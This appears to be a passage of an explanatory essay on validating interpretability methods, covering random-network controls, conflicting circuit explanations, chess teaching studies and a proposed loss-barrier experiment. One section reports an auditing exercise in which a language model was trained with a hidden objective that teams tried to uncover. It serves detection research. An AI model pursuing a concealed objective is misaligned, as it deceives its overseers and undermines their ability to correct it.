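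Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, objects to relying on known mechanisms at all and proposes that neuroscientists try their methods on artificial networks, where they can record and change every unit. For example, neuroscientists have long studied how selectively individual cells respond. Studies of artificial networks suggest that this selectivity matters much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong selectivity can accompany worse performance.

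She prefers to test methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet, because researchers who already know the answer may find it partly by using that knowledge. Built-in mechanisms also tend to be ones that people can easily imagine. Instead, a method should lead to a hypothesis, and a new experiment should test it. For example, OpenAI used its circuit for closing brackets to predict, correctly, that long lists would confuse the model. Networks with known mechanisms are still useful for measuring how much a method misses, which is hard to do when nobody knows the full answer.

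### Control: the same method on a random network

If a method finds equally convincing explanations in a network that has learned nothing, those explanations are not evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features. They compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

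The researchers scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it picked out the right words in other passages. In many cases, especially in the larger models, random networks scored about as well as trained ones. The researchers also gave a trained model a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the scoring method can detect when features have no pattern.

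A random network can have features that are easy to describe, such as one active only on the word "bank", because it responds to the same word in a similar way each time, even without learning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words, using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of activity on each word. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. So the trained models had more complex features, but the usual scores didn't detect the difference.

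One can also randomise part of the method instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with ones in which they had fixed or restricted some of the weights to random values:

| What the score measures | Ordinary autoencoder | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
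| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted versions could still turn each feature's direction by up to about 37 degrees, so it had some room to learn. But in a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four ordinary designs found only 7% to 9% of them, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

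The same control would suit many operations on models. For example, before trusting a small circuit obtained by pruning, a researcher could run the same pruning search on an untrained network. If that also produced a small circuit that does the task, the search would be creating the circuit rather than finding something the model had learned.

### Repetition: when explanations disagree

Two teams of researchers can explain the same network differently, as happened with small networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). *A Toy Model of Universality* describes the networks as multiplying matrices that represent the permutations. Dashiell Stander and co-workers argued instead that the networks sort permutations into families called cosets.

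In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This explains much of what each team had seen.

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs to compare the explanations. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and computing the guarantee was about three times faster than checking every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, we can't tell from the missing guarantee whether the explanation is wrong or the proof is too loose.

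Combining explanations won't always settle a disagreement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and co-workers searched for explanations of small networks that compute simple logical functions, and found many incompatible ones that met the usual standards. The problem is easy to reproduce by hand. Consider a network that checks whether two yes-or-no inputs x and y are different:

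output = ½[relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)] + ½[relu(x + y) − 2·relu(x + y − 1)]

Both expressions in square brackets equal 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the network answers "yes" if the output is above 0.25. If we deleted either half, the other would still output 0.5 for different inputs and 0 for matching ones, so every answer would stay the same. One researcher might therefore conclude that the network compares its inputs, and another that it counts them.

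One reply is that several explanations can be useful at once. Here both researchers have correctly described part of the network, and they are wrong only if they claim to have described all of it. An intervention can expose that mistake. If the network only compared its inputs, deleting the first half would ruin its answers, but they don't change.

Two descriptions of a network can differ yet agree on every real input. For example, we could describe the first half as checking whether exactly one input is on, or as measuring the distance between the two inputs. These descriptions give different results for an input of 0.5, but the same results when each input is 0 or 1. If the network only ever receives 0 and 1, a researcher can use whichever description is more convenient.

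### Use: teaching people and finding planted flaws

Magnus Carlsen's apparent borrowing from AlphaZero suggests that people can learn from a model, but it isn't a controlled test. Nielsen describes a study of how the top ten players changed their chess in 2019. Carlsen advanced his h-pawn early 333% more often with White and 175% more often with Black. His two most common openings with White in 2019 were ones he hadn't played in 2018. He also gained 37 rating points, while none of the others gained more than 6, and six lost points.

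The study found few such changes in the other nine players. If reading about AlphaZero's games were enough, we might expect more of them to have changed. Carlsen also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which helped, or whether he would have improved anyway.

Lisa Schut and co-workers tested teaching more directly. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations and found chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. This is better evidence than Carlsen's games because the researchers chose what to teach and measured the players before and after. But the study had only four players. A larger one could include a group that practises on equally difficult positions chosen without the concepts, to measure how much of the improvement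 comes from practice alone.

An auditing exercise tests whether an operation helps people find a flaw in a model. One group of researchers plants the flaw, and other teams try to identify it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-workers at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows that such access can help, but not how much understanding the weights contributed, since the teams could also search the training data for clues.

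An exercise can show that an operation helped only if some teams work without it. If eight out of ten teams find the flaw with the operation and seven out of ten find it without, the operation has added little. The exercise should also include models without a flaw, because a team that is suspicious of every model will find every flaw. Both comparisons proved useful in 2026. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, testing models without a flaw revealed when the method stopped working, and in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a simpler method did about as well as an elaborate one.

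### A protocol for loss barriers

We don't yet know whether a loss barrier between two fine-tuned language models predicts that they rely on different cues, because Juneja and colleagues found clear groups among copies of BERT but not of RoBERTa. The following experiment would test this by planting a cue, as Lubana and colleagues did with image classifiers.

**The models and the planted difference.** Fine-tune 60 copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, and do the same with RoBERTa. Add a weekday to the end of each review. The copies of each model form three groups of 20:

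| Group | Training data | Cue the models should use |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | "Monday" after every positive review and "Tuesday" after every negative one | The weekday |
| Words | The same reviews, with the two weekdays assigned at random | The words of the review |
| Control | Different film reviews with random weekdays, and twice as much training | The words of the review |

All copies of a model start from the same weights, including those of the last layer, but see their training reviews in different random orders. We can check that the planting worked by switching the weekdays in 500 new reviews and counting how many answers change. The share that change should be above 90% in the weekday group and below 5% in the other two. If it isn't, the training needs adjusting before anyone measures a barrier.

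Someone who doesn't know which group each model belongs to measures the barriers at ten equal steps along each line. They use another 500 reviews in which the weekday matches the verdict, so that all the models can do well. They should also try aligning the models' units, and keep the smaller of the barriers measured with and without alignment.

The first 400 pairs each contain a weekday model and a words model, which use different cues. Another 400 pairs each contain a words model and a control model, which differ in their data and amount of training but should use the same cue. The score is the probability that a random different-cue pair has a larger barrier than a random same-cue pair, with ties counting as half. For example, if the different-cue pairs have barriers of 0.9 and 0.6 and the same-cue pairs have 0.7 and 0.1, the different-cue pair has the larger barrier in three of the four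 comparisons, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Each model appears in many pairs, so the researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling models rather than pairs.

The baseline is the same score computed with the ordinary distance between the two models' weights instead of the barrier. This distance is easier to measure and separated Juneja and colleagues' groups about as well.

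The researchers should set the thresholds for failure before they start. They could reasonably decide that the prediction fails if the barrier scores below 0.8 for either BERT or RoBERTa. It would also fail if no pair has a barrier, because the score would then be 0.5. If the barrier scores above 0.8 but doesn't clearly beat the distance between the weights, it does predict different cues, but measuring it adds nothing beyond what the distance already provides. Juneja and colleagues' results make this last outcome quite likely.

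If the barrier passes this test, the researchers should repeat the test with differences that nobody planted. They could train 40 new copies of each model on the same reviews, with the weekday matching the verdict in 90% of them, and vary only the order of the reviews. Some copies may rely on the weekday more than others. The researchers would use the barriers to predict which pairs of copies differ most in this reliance, then check by switching the weekdays in the reviews. If the copies do differ but the barriers don't predict which pairs differ most, the earlier success probably came from the difference in training data rather than the difference in cues.
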